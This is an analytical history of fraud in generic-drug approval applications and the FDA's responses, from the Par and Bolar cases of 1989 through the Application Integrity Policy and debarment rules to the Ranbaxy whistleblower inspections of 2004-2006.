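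Perkal's lawyer said Perkal had kept quiet through eight government inquiries because Bolar's president had threatened Perkal's family. The judge thought financial ruin was the greater threat, since Bolar's products accounted for more than half of the laboratory's business. Perkal came forward in December 1990, a year and a half after the switch, when it had become clear that prosecutors would indict Bolar's top executives.

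A stored sample can expose a fraud years later, as one did at Interpharm. But in 1989 a sample was reliable only if the people storing it were honest. The FDA later set rules for who must keep samples and for how long. In both the Par and PharmaKinetics cases, investigators learned of the switch because someone who knew about it talked. Dingell conceded that a routine inspection would probably not have uncovered the fraud at Par.

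### Can an audit clear a company?

Once inspectors had found several false applications at one company, the FDA had to worry about all the company's other applications, and checking them meant going through an enormous amount of paper. The FDA's *Orders for Post-Approval Record Reviews* (1992) explains that companies in this position hired outside consultants to review their records and report to the agency. Without this help, the FDA would have had trouble determining how many products were affected.

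Vogel thought such reviews had a basic weakness. Par had recently audited 95% of its products, and at a hearing in December 1990 Vogel told the subcommittee that where people have falsified records, an auditor who relies on them may only be "confirming that false records corroborate each other." If Par's employees had agreed to falsify the inventory card for the antidepressant, an auditor who compared it with the batch record would have found that they matched, and might have taken this as evidence that the batch was genuine.

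Vogel's remedy was to interview the people who had made the drugs and ask whether the records were right. This immediately ran into trouble because some of the people named in Par's records did not want to discuss them, and about 40 employees of Par and Quad had hired criminal lawyers. The criminal investigation gave employees a strong reason to keep quiet when the auditors most needed to hear from them. Dingell compared the whole arrangement to a "fox watching the chicken coop."

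American Therapeutics had pleaded guilty to paying off FDA employees, and its chief executive had been convicted of bribery and fled the country. The company hired an independent consultant to review its applications. When the FDA rechecked the first four reviews, it found false information or discrepancies in all four that the consultant had not identified. The subcommittee's staff mentioned false statements about the size of exhibit batches, the kind of problem inspectors had been finding since the spring of 1989.

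Vogel told American Therapeutics' lawyer that the company should shut down until it had resolved the matter. On December 17, 1990, two days before the hearing, the company handed over its conclusions on all the audits. The next day it agreed to temporarily stop distributing its products so that the FDA could study them. It had also agreed to withdraw nine applications that contained false statements.

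Four reviews is a small sample, and the first four may not have been typical. Still, all four failed, which gave the FDA good reason to distrust the rest. This result supports Vogel's distrust of audits more than it supports the particular reason Vogel gave. If the false records had agreed with each other perfectly, FDA investigators would have had trouble finding anything wrong in the same files. They did find problems, which suggests that the consultant had missed visible contradictions, perhaps through carelessness or reluctance to give a paying client bad news. A second audit of the same papers would not solve the harder problem of false records that do corroborate each other.

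Other audits worked better. Chelsea reviewed about 200 approved and pending applications and found signs of rewritten records in at least 11, in addition to the nine that the FDA had already challenged. It kept reporting problems until September 1991 and eventually gave up its approvals for 55 products. Superpharm's review covered 97 applications. By December 1990 the company had asked to withdraw 11 and was preparing to withdraw 26 more, though the FDA had not yet begun its own thorough spot-checks of that review.

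The FDA could reasonably believe a company that reported its own false records, since the admission cost the company money and might lead to prosecution, but it had much less reason to believe one that reported finding nothing. Yet the FDA needed audits mainly to learn which of a dishonest company's remaining drugs it could leave on sale, and for that it had to rely on reports of finding nothing.

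The best evidence in these cases came from sources that the people falsifying the records did not fully control, such as private notebooks, stored samples and witnesses. The FDA's *Compliance Policy* later put the number of generic companies found to have falsified application data at eleven. That number includes only the companies that were caught, and inspectors could miss one, as the Mutual case shows.

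### What the laboratory tests showed

While inspectors were reading records, the FDA also tested the drugs. Patients wanted to know whether their medicines worked, which could not be determined directly from records. According to *FDA Ensures Equivalence of Generic Drugs* (Yorke, 1995), more than 300 scientists at 17 FDA laboratories analyzed about 2,500 samples of the 30 most prescribed generics. They checked, among other things, that each sample contained the right drug in the right amount and dissolved properly.

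Only 27 samples failed, or about 1.1%. The FDA had found a similar rate in its surveys of brand-name and generic drugs over the previous five years. Young told Congress that the top 30 generics, which made up 76% of the market, were safe "at least as far as we have looked," and that the agency had not approved any "poison pills."

The FDA tested 429 batches of 24 drugs for which a slightly wrong dose is dangerous, because critics of generics could argue that these were the riskiest. The batches came from 73 generic and brand-name manufacturers. Five failed, all of them aminophylline, an asthma drug, from two companies. The Pink Sheet reported that they contained the wrong amount of a stabilizing ingredient, although one of the companies, Duramed, maintained that another ingredient was interfering with the test.

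These results are good evidence that most generics on sale in 1989 and 1990 contained what their labels listed, but poor evidence about whether the companies' applications were true. For example, Quantum's nystatin, an antifungal drug, failed the laboratory tests because it was too weak, yet it was not among the 25 Quantum products whose approvals the FDA wanted to withdraw because of untrue statements and omissions.

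A tablet can pass testing even if its file is false. The company may have invented a twelve-month stability result for a drug that does keep for twelve months. It may have tested the brand-name drug in volunteers because its own product was not ready, and then developed a decent copy. Or its product may contain the full dose but release it too slowly in the body. Laboratory dissolution tests can catch some of these slow-releasing products, but they are a rough substitute for measuring the drug in people's blood. A passing test also covers only the batch that was sampled, while an approval lets a company keep making the drug for years.

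Some changes that looked harmless on paper did matter. Vogel described a company that changed how it processed the active ingredient in an epilepsy drug without asking the FDA. The change affected how the drug dissolved and could have left patients with too little of it in their blood, and the company had not checked. Pharmaceutical Basics sold a copy of the hormone drug Megace that turned out not to be equivalent to the original, apparently because the company had switched raw material suppliers after making its exhibit batch.

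When Chelsea finally recalled its 53 products, it maintained that the inaccuracies in its applications raised no explicit safety concerns. The FDA put the recall in Class II, which implies a safety hazard. Its policy was to use that class whenever a company had made misstatements in its submissions, whether or not anyone had found a defective pill.

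## 1990 to 1994: rules adopted against bribery and false data

By late 1990 the FDA had learned several ways that false data could get past its reviewers, but it was still dealing with dishonest companies case by case. Over the next few years, the agency and Congress adopted standing rules based on what they had learned. Some made false data harder to submit, and others made the penalties for getting caught more severe.

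### Stored samples, larger batches and visits before approval

The drugs that volunteers had taken were the crucial evidence in the Dyazide cases, but no rule had required anyone to keep samples of them. In November 1990 the FDA issued an interim rule requiring whoever ran a bioequivalence study, whether a contract laboratory or the manufacturer, to store samples of the drugs for five years, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General. They had to keep enough for the FDA to repeat five times all the tests that a batch must pass before sale. The rule also told FDA inspectors to collect samples before approval so that an agency laboratory could test them. If the rule had been in force in 1986, an inspector following it might have noticed that Interpharm's test tablets were peach while its product was blue.

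A manufacturer that wants to swap samples stored at a contract laboratory needs the laboratory's help. Bolar got such help from PharmaKinetics in 1989, and the rule did not address laboratories that depend on one customer for much of their income.

The FDA also began to insist on larger exhibit batches. For tablets and capsules, the usual minimum became 100,000 units or a tenth of the planned production batch, whichever was larger. A small batch that chemists mix carefully in a research laboratory may not behave like one from the production line. A large batch is also harder to fake, because the company has to account for more raw material. But a company whose batch falls short of the minimum has a reason to overstate its size, as Par did with its muscle relaxant.

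The third change was the pre-approval inspection program, which addressed the complaint that FDA reviewers never visited laboratories or plants. Inspectors check whether the plant can make the drug reliably at commercial scale and whether it follows the process in the application. They also compare the application's figures with the raw data. Inspectors did largely the same checks in 1989, but now they do them before patients take the drug.

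These visits can work well. In March 2008 inspectors at a Ranbaxy site in India found that employees had signed exhibit batch records for days when they were not at the plant, according to an FDA letter (2009). Ranbaxy withdrew the application. But the FDA does not inspect before every approval, and a company that has just applied knows that inspectors may come. The comparison may also miss false records that agree with each other, a weakness Vogel saw in audits.

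### The Application Integrity Policy

The FDA normally dealt with one application at a time, so a company caught falsifying one could expect reviewers to continue with its others. The Application Integrity Policy (AIP) of September 1991 allowed the agency to put all of a company's applications on hold. In *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities; Final Policy* (1991), the agency explained that every company caught paying FDA employees had also submitted fraudulent data, and that when it found fraud or discrepancies in one of a company's applications, it usually found more in the others.

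The FDA can invoke the policy when a "pattern or practice" of wrongful conduct raises a significant question about whether a company's data are reliable. It does not need a criminal conviction or proof that anyone meant to deceive. *Application Integrity Policy*, the agency's internal instructions, defines a pattern as more than one error or act involving something important to the evaluation of an application. A practice can be a single act. Incompetence and negligence also count, which makes sense because a botched test can make a shelf life as unreliable as invented data would.

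The FDA then carries out a validity assessment, in which it determines how far the problem extends, inspects the company and reviews the company's own audit. Meanwhile, FDA scientists generally stop reviewing the affected applications, which can include ones where nobody has yet found false data.

The FDA's Application Integrity Policy (AIP) moves much of the burden of proof to the company. To withdraw an approval, the FDA has to give its reasons and offer a hearing. Under the AIP, the FDA only needs to raise a significant question, and the company must then produce "positive evidence" that its data can be trusted. The company has to hire an outside consultant, withdraw questionable applications, and remove anyone who may have been involved from FDA-regulated work. The consultant sends reports to the FDA and the company at the same time, so the company cannot tone them down first. Finally,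 the FDA inspects again.

Delay therefore costs the company money, because it cannot get new drugs approved during the hold. But it can still sell drugs that already have approval. The FDA still has to ask for a recall of those drugs or go through the slower withdrawal procedure.

If an application contains fraudulent data, the company normally cannot fix it by submitting genuine results. It has to submit a new application that identifies what was false in the old one, and its most senior responsible official must certify that the new one is true. One company that said it was cooperating with investigators objected to having to reapply, but the FDA refused to make a general exception. If companies could replace false data later, they could file invented twelve-month stability results on the first possible day, keep their place in the review queue, and substitute the real results when the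 tests were finished. The agency can still let a company correct an honest mistake by amendment.

The policy has some large gaps. It does not legally bind companies or the FDA, and managers can keep reviewing a drug that patients badly need, such as a new AIDS treatment. One commenter pointed out that a company had no incentive to report fraud it discovered in its own files if it thought the FDA was unlikely to find it. The Defense Department counted voluntary disclosure in a contractor's favor. The FDA agreed that incentives were important but said they belonged in a broader policy on penalties. The omission was significant because the agency had needed insiders to expose some of the worst frauds of 1989.

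Companies had a different complaint. In *What You Don't Know about AIP Can Hurt You*, written for medical device makers, the lawyer Gibbs (2005) argued that no statute explicitly lets the FDA stop reviewing sound applications because a different one is suspect. A company gets no formal notice or hearing before it goes on the list, and reportedly no device maker had got off it in less than a year. Gibbs's request for a week's notice seems reasonable, since the FDA has usually inspected the company and collected its evidence by then. Gibbs's proposal that the FDA lift a hold without a final inspection once an independent auditor is satisfied is harder to accept, given how much American Therapeutics' consultant had missed.

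The FDA has used the policy sparingly. In August 2026 the *Application Integrity Policy List* named 11 companies, four of them under the agency's drug center. One was Superpharm, which had gone out of business. Since 2003 the agency had added two drug makers, Ranbaxy in 2009 and Hill Dermaceuticals in 2011, and Hill stayed on the list for ten years. The list does not include holds on single applications. Gibbs says the FDA's device center reportedly used these often. It is hard to tell whether so few companies appear because the policy deters fraud or because the FDA rarely finds enough evidence to invoke it.

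### Debarment and fines

In 1991 the FDA had no power to ban a dishonest company or employee from the drug business. Congress gave it that power in the Generic Drug Enforcement Act, which the House passed by 413 votes to 0 and President George H. W. Bush signed on May 13, 1992. The act's main penalty is debarment. A debarred company cannot submit generic drug applications or help with anyone else's, and a debarred person cannot work in any capacity for a company that has a drug approved or under review.

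Some convictions require the FDA to debar, and in other cases it can choose. The main provisions are in the U.S. Code's *Debarment, temporary denial of approval, and suspension*:

| | Mandatory debarment | Permissive debarment |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Federal felony connected with developing or getting approval for a generic, if convicted after May 13, 1992. Lasts 1 to 10 years, or permanently for a repeat within 10 years. | Earlier or lesser convictions connected with generics. Lasts up to 5 years. |
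| Individuals | Federal felony connected with the development, approval or regulation of any drug. Permanent. | Lesser drug convictions and some other crimes of dishonesty. Can also cover people without convictions who took part, and senior managers who knew and did nothing. Lasts up to 5 years. |

The Act also gave the FDA a faster way to stop sales. If a company is under federal investigation and has made a pattern of false statements about two or more generics, the agency must suspend distribution of the affected drugs. If it cannot tell which of many drugs are affected, it can suspend all the company's generics except those the fraud probably did not make less safe or effective. It must also make an exception if patients would otherwise run short. This power could have been useful against Chelsea when the company was refusing, for a long time, to recall its drugs.

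The Act added fines for lying to the FDA about a generic, bribing FDA employees or obstructing FDA investigations. The limits are $250,000 per violation for a person and $1 million for a company, according to the U.S. Code's *Civil penalties*. These fines are small compared with what the first company to file for approval of a generic can earn, although criminal fines can be larger. An informant can receive up to half of a fine, but no more than $250,000, and nothing if he or she "materially participated" in the fraud. Chemists who wrote down false results on a manager's orders often know the most about a fraud, but they would probably get nothing.

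The FDA debarred 71 people in the Act's first 15 years, 32 of them from the generic drug scandal, but never a company. These figures come from *FDA's Faulty Safeguards Against Corruption* (2008), a highly critical report by the Republican minority staff of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. One reason the FDA debarred no companies is that the law does not allow it to debar a company for lying about a brand-name drug, or for crimes committed after a generic is approved.

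The agency also took no action in some cases that the law covered. It permanently debarred Bolar's chief executive but not Bolar itself, although the company's 1991 conviction allowed but did not require debarment. Copley Pharmaceutical changed how it made four generics without telling the FDA and falsified records to hide the changes. It pleaded guilty in 1997 and was ordered to pay $10.65 million, but the FDA did not propose to debar it. In another case, the agency said it took no action because criminal penalties were already a sufficient deterrent. The committee staff replied that Congress had also wanted to protect the approval process from people and companies that had corrupted it.

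Even for individuals, debarment was slow. From 2000 on, the FDA took more than 38 months on average to begin debarring someone, while the Federal Communications Commission took about eight months to complete a debarment. In early 2026 the FDA's debarment list contained about 150 people, including Charles Chang and Steven Colton, but still no companies.

### How many were convicted

By July 1992, 29 people and eight companies had pleaded guilty or been found guilty of fraud or corruption, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General. Five of the people were FDA employees. The investigation was continuing, and the count does not include Mutual, which pleaded guilty in 1994.

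Other official counts differ partly because officials made them earlier. The FDA's 1991 policy mentions four employees who took illegal gifts, and a House report on the bill that became the 1992 Act gives 26 guilty pleas and convictions. The FDA's figure of 11 companies differs because it is the number that had falsified data, whether or not a court had convicted them.

### Reviewing the reviewers

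None of these measures changed how the FDA assigned applications for review, the process Chang had exploited. In September 1992 the HHS Office of Inspector General reported that its auditors had found the conditions that allowed the manipulation still in place in 1991. The White House budget office had meanwhile taken generic drug reviews off its list of high-risk programs, saying the major corrections were complete.

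In June 1992 the FDA fixed the most obvious problem by making it harder for a branch chief to send a favored company's application to a fast reviewer. Under the new system, which the FDA called random assignment, the oldest unreviewed application in a branch went to the next available reviewer, with a few documented exceptions. The auditors welcomed the change but noted that the FDA was still working on written standards for reviewers and an independent check on their work.

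Favoritism was also still difficult to spot from the outside. In October the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Review of the Food and Drug Administration's Generic Drug Management Information* (1992) compared how long different companies waited for approval of the same drug. Two companies applied to copy albuterol, an asthma drug, ten days apart in 1988. One waited 350 days and the other 1,004. For sulindac, an anti-inflammatory, the company that applied first waited 1,427 days, while one that applied eleven weeks later waited 291.

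Companies had filed these applications before the scandal broke, so the gaps are not evidence that favoritism continued into the 1990s. They may not be evidence of favoritism, since a poor application takes longer to fix. The FDA's tracking system did not separate the days an application spent with reviewers from the days the agency spent waiting for the company to reply, so managers looking at a 1,004-day approval could not tell whether the company or the FDA was responsible for the delay.

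Congress's audit agency, the GAO, next reviewed FDA inspections and enforcement. *FDA Drug Enforcement Actions* (1994) found no inappropriate actions, but concluded that the FDA could not be sure its district offices were choosing and inspecting companies fairly, or sending enforcement recommendations to headquarters. Each district trained its own investigators, so two plants with the same faults might get different results. In response, the FDA was developing certification standards for investigators.

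### American plants and paper records

The rules of the early 1990s responded to fraud at American companies, and they worked best in the United States. An inspector could arrive at a Long Island plant without warning, return the next week, and interview former employees who lived nearby. Prosecutors could subpoena witnesses and charge executives. Mandatory debarment requires a federal conviction, which is much harder to obtain against someone who works abroad and never visits the United States.

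Surprise inspections are also harder to carry out abroad. Inspectors may need visas and help with travel, and a company that learns they are coming has time to prepare. Par and Bolar substituted samples or invented records while inspectors were already investigating them. A company with several weeks' notice could do this more carefully and also coach its staff.

The inspectors of 1989 learned a great deal from paper records such as inventory cards and private notebooks, and a bound notebook is hard to rewrite without leaving traces. As laboratories moved to computers, an analyst could repeat a failed test until it passed and delete the earlier results. The printed report would show only the passing result, so an inspector would have to search the instrument's files and electronic logs to find the others.

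## 2004 to 2006: a whistleblower and two inspections of one Ranbaxy plant

In 2004 Ranbaxy was India's largest drug maker and had been the first foreign generic company to sell its drugs in the United States. Its US applications had to meet requirements the FDA added after the 1989 scandal, such as larger exhibit batches and bioequivalence studies by an independent laboratory. But World Health Organization (WHO) inspectors, who were checking AIDS drugs meant for poor countries, were the first outsiders to find serious problems in its data.

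### Identical results from different patients

WHO keeps a list of "prequalified" medicines, and UN agencies can buy AIDS drugs only if they are on it. In 2004 WHO began inspecting the contract laboratories that had run bioequivalence studies for these drugs. Such inspections were unusual at the time; according to WHO's *Three aids medicines will be removed from prequalification list this week*, a European rule requiring them had come into force only that May.

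In late May WHO's inspectors found poor practice at a laboratory that had tested two AIDS drugs for Cipla, another Indian company. They found similar problems at a laboratory that had worked for Ranbaxy, and in August WHO took three Ranbaxy drugs off the list. A laboratory that had tested a different Cipla drug passed inspection.

WHO's announcement was mild and did not name Ranbaxy's laboratory. WHO said the three drugs met quality specifications but lacked proof of bioequivalence, because the laboratory had not followed the rules for clinical practice and data handling. The tablets apparently contained the right ingredients, but nobody could be sure they worked like the originals.

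Eban identified the laboratory as Vimta and described much more serious problems. According to The Week's *Capping a scandal* (2019), an extract from Eban's later book on Ranbaxy, the French inspector Olivier LeBlaye found that many of the patients in the study did not seem to exist and that the graphs for different patients were identical. Identical graphs would be very unlikely in a real study, because people absorb the same tablet at different speeds and their results would not match across a dozen or more blood samples each.

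Vimta's technical director told Eban that the laboratory had carried out its studies "as required." He said the studies were not meant for use outside India and that Ranbaxy had submitted them to other countries without Vimta's knowledge. WHO's public statements don't settle who was at fault. In November 2004, aidsmap, an HIV news service, quoted WHO as reporting "serious discrepancies" between the contract laboratories' original results and those presented to WHO. Someone at a laboratory could have caused these discrepancies, but so could someone at a drug company after the laboratory had finished.

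The FDA did not routinely inspect contract laboratories. A spokesman said in aidsmap's *WHO removes three Ranbaxy antiretrovirals from prequalification list* that the agency tended to choose them by risk, so a laboratory with past problems was more likely to be inspected. This is a sensible policy when there are few inspectors, but a laboratory that has never been inspected may have no past problems on record.

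### Ten days of checking from the inside

Rajinder Kumar had joined Ranbaxy as head of research and development two months earlier, from the brand-name company GlaxoSmithKline. In August 2004 he met regulators in South Africa, which was buying Ranbaxy's AIDS drugs. On the flight home, according to Eban, another Ranbaxy executive told him that the problems weren't limited to Vimta or to AIDS drugs. The next morning, August 18, Kumar showed WHO's letter to Dinesh Thakur, an American-trained engineer on his staff, and told him to find out how widespread the problems were.

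Thakur was Ranbaxy's director of project and information management, responsible for its portfolio of products, according to the law firm Skadden (2013). He assigned regions of the world to his project managers, who checked what Ranbaxy had told regulators in each region against the company's own data.

FDA inspectors make much the same comparison in a pre-approval inspection, but Thakur's staff could do it more easily because they could question the company's scientists as colleagues. They also covered many countries at once, so they could notice when data from one market turned up in an application to another. Thakur also told Eban that the falsification was "common knowledge" among senior managers. He said that a company regulatory official told him Ranbaxy took the greatest liberties where regulation was weakest, and advised him to start with Africa. The official disputes this and says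 management ordered the review because it did not know about misconduct.

After ten days, the team had found enough for Kumar to send a four-page report to Brian Tempest, the chief executive. Eban, who obtained more than 1,000 confidential Ranbaxy documents, writes that the report said most of the company's filings in Brazil, Mexico, Russia, the Middle East, Africa and several Asian countries contained invented data or data from other products or countries. Ranbaxy had fully and accurately tested only eight of the 163 products approved and sold in Brazil since 2000. It had also blended HIV drug ingredients that failed purity tests with good ones until the mixture passed.

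Much of this was easy to establish from inside the company, where a reviewer could compare applications with the archive. If an application reported a twelve-month stability result and the archive contained no stability study, the reviewer needed no further analysis. A regulator in Brazil saw only the application and couldn't make that comparison.

US applications were a smaller part of the problem in 2004, but former employees told Eban that Ranbaxy had taken shortcuts with them too, sometimes testing small research batches and describing them to the FDA as much larger exhibit batches. Par had done something similar with its muscle relaxant in the 1980s. Company scientists also told Thakur's staff that managers had directed them to use brand-name drugs in place of Ranbaxy's own in bioequivalence studies.

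That fall Kumar presented the findings to five members of the board's scientific committee, including Tempest and the company's chairman. In 24 slides, he reported that more than 200 products in more than 40 countries had "elements of data that were fabricated to support business needs." The count covers products with at least one fabricated element, including some that Ranbaxy had partly tested and some it had not tested at all. Kumar proposed withdrawing the affected drugs, repeating the suspect tests and telling regulators about every case of switched data. He said he would resign unless he got full authority to fix the problems.

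According to Eban, the directors responded with silence, and only one, a scientist, seemed surprised by the findings. Kumar resigned within two days. He confirmed this account to Eban and said the support he needed from the board and senior managers "was not forthcoming." Tempest declined to comment.

Court records support the main points of this account. The Japanese company Daiichi Sankyo, which bought control of Ranbaxy in 2008, later brought an arbitration claim against the sellers, who included the brothers Malvinder and Shivinder Singh, accusing them of hiding Kumar's report. In *BAZ v BBA and others and other matters*, a Singapore judgment that omits the parties' names, Ang (2018) described it as an internal report of September 2004 on practices "involving false data for submissions to regulatory agencies in several countries." Two of the three arbitrators found that the sellers had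 fraudulently concealed the report, while the third thought there was not enough evidence of fraud.

The sellers denied any active concealment. They argued that they had no duty to mention the report because it was not a material document, according to *Daiichi Sankyo Company Limited versus Malvinder Mohan Singh and Ors*, a Delhi High Court judgment (Nath, 2018). When the Indian press reported details of the award, the Singhs' holding company called the story "malicious," according to BloombergQuint's *Ranbaxy owners deliberately buried information from Daiichi Sankyo* (2016). The report's existence and subject are therefore well established. The account of the silent boardroom relies on Kumar and Eban, and the figure for Brazil relies on the documents Eban obtained.

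In November 2004 Ranbaxy withdrew more AIDS drugs from WHO's list and promised to retest them. Some AIDS advocates praised the company because they believed it was dealing firmly with a bad contractor. Ranbaxy's executives had decided not to disclose any further problems, according to Eban. WHO put the drugs back on its list in August 2005, after new bioequivalence tests at laboratories the company called "globally recognised", according to aidsmap's *Ranbaxy says seven ARV products are back on WHO list*. The new tests answered WHO's objection, but a bioequivalence study can't show whether a drug stays stable in a hot climate, which was one of Thakur's main worries.

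### Data that matched too well

Kathy Spreen, who worked at Ranbaxy's US office, had begun to suspect false data without seeing any of these files. She had spent 15 years at the drug companies Wyeth and AstraZeneca before joining Ranbaxy in May 2004 as executive director of clinical medicine. A few months later, while preparing slides on Riomet, a version of the diabetes drug metformin, she was impressed that the curve of its concentration in the blood seemed to match the brand-name drug's perfectly. About a month later she saw the same thing in the data for Sotret, Ranbaxy's version of the acne drug Accutane, and began to worry. She recalled thinking that results too good to be true were probably made up.

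Real measurements vary even when the drug is the same. Suppose that the 24 volunteers in the invented example of the weak generic, whose absorption varied by about 23% from one dose to the next, had taken the brand-name drug both times. Over many such studies, the measured ratio would average 100%, but it would differ from 100% by more than one percentage point in about seven out of eight of them. For the two curves to lie exactly on top of each other, the measurements would also have to match every time the staff drew blood.

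Blood-level curves that match exactly suggest that someone copied or invented the numbers, rather than switching tablets as Bolar and Vitarine did. Even volunteers who take the brand-name drug twice have somewhat different blood levels each time.

But Spreen's evidence was weaker than the identical graphs from Vimta. Slides like hers usually show averages across all the volunteers, which smooth out individual differences, so two honest averages can look very close. She rightly asked her colleagues in India for the underlying data. They kept promising to send it, then told her that it was a "mess" and that they would be embarrassed, and they never sent it. Spreen told Eban that on a trip to India in 2004, Kumar quietly confirmed that crucial test data for many drugs did not exist.

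Looking for missing variation mostly catches careless forgers. Someone who understood the statistics could add a few percent of random error to each invented result, and neither Spreen nor an FDA reviewer would notice anything odd in the curves. A request for raw data is harder to satisfy with fakes, because the company has to invent chromatograms (the traces that laboratory instruments print), logbook entries and dates that all agree.

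In early 2005, regulators and aid groups began asking for the data behind more of Ranbaxy's drugs, and the company had trouble with such requests. In one of the e-mails that Eban obtained, a company scientist refused to send the data for an antibiotic intended for sale in Spain because the archived data and the data the company had filed were "Differing Entirely." The head of the stability group at the Dewas plant wrote that "data is not available for any of the products" on a list of 22 that needed routine updates. Colleagues had copied Malvinder Singh on many of these e-mails. His spokesperson denied "all suggestion of impropriety or misconduct."

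Spreen spent more than a year trying to persuade senior executives to follow the rules, and resigned in June 2005. Congressional investigators later took her testimony, but she told Eban that nothing came of it.

### Thakur's messages to the FDA

Thakur stayed after Kumar left, but had no one to protect him. Three months after the board presentation, internal auditors arrived in his department for what they called a routine review and stayed for ten weeks. The company then accused him of looking at pornography on his office computer. Thakur says its IT department planted the evidence. He resigned in April 2005.

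On August 15 he opened an e-mail account under a false name and wrote to regulators in the United States, Britain and Brazil and at WHO. He posed as a Ranbaxy scientist whose bosses were forcing him to falsify data, and wrote in deliberately broken English. Nobody answered. Eban attributes this to the message not being detailed or authoritative enough. The disguise probably made this worse, because it hid that the writer had managed a review of the company's filings around the world. Regulators had little reason to choose this message over other anonymous complaints, some of which must come from competitors or employees with a grudge.

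Thakur then wrote directly to the FDA's commissioner, Lester Crawford, alleging that Ranbaxy was selling "untested, spurious, ineffective medication." This time Edwin Rivera-Martinez, who headed investigations and pre-approval compliance at the agency's drug center, wrote back and asked for a conference call. Thakur had hoped to prompt an investigation without being involved himself, but he reluctantly agreed.

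After that the FDA had a source it could question. He could explain which plants and records were suspect, and former colleagues were still telling him what was going on at Ranbaxy. In 2005 or 2006 he also gave US authorities a copy of Kumar's report, which described the fraud in the company's own words. The FDA would have had trouble telling whether an anonymously sent copy was genuine without talking to someone who had helped to prepare the report.

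The FDA's public account agrees with Thakur's on the timing. At a press briefing in September 2008, Deborah Autor, the drug center's head of compliance, said that in August 2005 the agency had received information about Ranbaxy that included "suggestions of fraudulent manufacture" at two plants, Dewas and Paonta Sahib (FDA, *Transcript of Media Briefing on Ranbaxy Labs*, 2008). Autor did not say who had supplied the information.

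Thakur's word was enough to start an investigation, and he expected quick action. Ten days after the conference call, the FDA announced that it had approved Ranbaxy's version of zidovudine for children with AIDS. When he protested, Rivera-Martinez replied that the agency had made the decision before Thakur contacted it, and that only proof of fraud could reverse it.

In October 2005 Rivera-Martinez's division asked for high-priority inspections of both plants. In its memorandum, the division advised inspectors to collect documents on the day they asked for them, because the informant had said that Ranbaxy "fabricated documents overnight during inspections." Thakur's team had heard of one case in which staff forged and backdated a written procedure, then left it overnight in a steam room to make the paper look old.

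The FDA then told Ranbaxy almost three months in advance that inspectors were coming, as was standard for inspections abroad. In January 2006 Thakur warned Rivera-Martinez that the company's senior leaders were "camped out" at both plants and that a "massive cover-up effort" was under way to produce documents the inspectors might want. Thakur had heard this from former colleagues and had not seen it himself.

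### Paonta Sahib in December 2004 and February 2006

FDA inspectors had last visited Paonta Sahib in December 2004, only weeks or a few months after Kumar told the board committee about fabricated data. According to Eban, the visit ended in "a clean bill of health." WHO had publicly removed three Ranbaxy drugs from its list that August, but its announcement concerned a contractor's studies and gave inspectors no reason to doubt the plant's stability records.

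Inspectors arrived on February 20, 2006, and stayed for five days. Stability testing was the main problem. They found hundreds of samples in refrigerators, though many belonged to studies of how a drug keeps at room temperature or, in accelerated tests, at higher temperatures. According to the FDA's 2009 letter to the company, the logbooks did not identify these samples or record how long they had been there. Without those records, nobody could confirm that a tablet reported to have spent six months in warm, humid air had done so.

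Eban adds that staff routinely discarded raw data and that a written company procedure let them discard or disregard it. According to FDAnews (2006), the FDA cited missing data and documentation and a shortage of staff to do the stability tests in its warning letter of June 15, 2006, and wrote that this "heightens our concerns" about the whole stability program.

Ranbaxy said the procedure was poorly worded. It wrote that it now understood "the negative connotation that these words may have conveyed" and that it had never thrown away or ignored any data. If Ranbaxy did spend weeks preparing for the inspectors, it is odd that nobody removed this procedure. Perhaps the people preparing the plant were so used to working this way that they didn't see how it would look to an outsider.

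Inspectors also took samples of Sotret, the acne drug whose blood data had worried Spreen. FDA tests found "lower potencies in these batches" before their expiration dates, according to The Pink Sheet's *Ranbaxy Stability Testing System Draws FDA GMP Warning Letter* (2006). Ranbaxy said that the FDA's test method was inaccurate. In 2008, the FDA's Autor told reporters that all the samples the agency had tested from the two plants had met their specifications, which is hard to reconcile with the 2006 result. In its 2013 guilty plea, Ranbaxy admitted selling adulterated drugs, including Sotret. This makes the earlier finding more believable, although a drug can be adulterated under the law without being weak.

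These findings were serious but did not yet prove fraud. Unlogged samples and discarded data could result from carelessness as well as dishonesty. The FDA later established from corrections Ranbaxy submitted that the company had reported false test dates.

### How much the inside information mattered

Inspectors visited Dewas, the other plant that the FDA's information concerned, in the same weeks of 2006. The three visits compare as follows:

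| | Paonta Sahib, December 2004 | Paonta Sahib, February 2006 | Dewas, February and March 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did inspectors have inside information? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Notice to the company | Unknown, but notice was usual abroad | Almost three months | Almost three months |
| Result | "Clean bill of health" | Significant violations | Some problems, none significant |
| Source for the result | Eban | FDA | FDA |

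The first two columns are good evidence that an informant helps. FDA inspectors visited the same plant twice, 14 months apart, and found serious problems only on the second visit, when they had been told where to look. The second result is more impressive because Ranbaxy had notice of the inspection and a whole winter to prepare. It may have concentrated on documents, as Thakur's warning suggests. Hundreds of unlogged samples would have been harder to deal with, because staff would have had to either throw them out and have nothing left to test, or log them and invent a history for each one.

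But the plant may have changed between the visits. In early 2005, according to Eban, Ranbaxy decided to move production of all its US drugs, along with AIDS drugs for a US aid program, from Dewas to Paonta Sahib. The company told UNICEF it was moving an AIDS drug to handle high demand, but internal e-mails suggest it also wanted to keep inspectors away from Dewas. Four days later, its HIV project manager wrote that "the last thing we want is to have another inspection at Dewas" before the company had fixed its problems. A plant that took on this much extra work could easily fall behind on stability tests, especially with too few people to do them.

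The samples also suggest that there may have been more to find in 2006, which could explain part of the difference between the two visits. Ranbaxy later listed 67 of the refrigerated samples that belonged to US applications and estimated that none had been there for more than 201 days. Counting back from the 2006 inspection, the oldest would have gone into the refrigerator in about August 2005. If the estimate is right, none of these samples were there when the inspectors came in December 2004. But Ranbaxy admitted that it lacked the records to be sure, and other samples could have been stored there earlier and removed.

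The evidence for the passing result in 2004 is also thin. It comes from a single sentence by Eban, which does not say which products or records the inspectors checked. If they were there to inspect one new drug, they may have had little reason to open the refrigerators.

Dewas is stronger evidence that a good tip is not enough. The FDA had the same informant and sent inspectors in the same season, but Autor said that the problems they documented there "were not significant." Yet a year earlier, the plant's own stability chief had written that there were no data for any of the 22 products on the list. Inspectors did find significant violations at Dewas in early 2008, but these concerned matters such as penicillin contamination and sterile production, not invented stability results.

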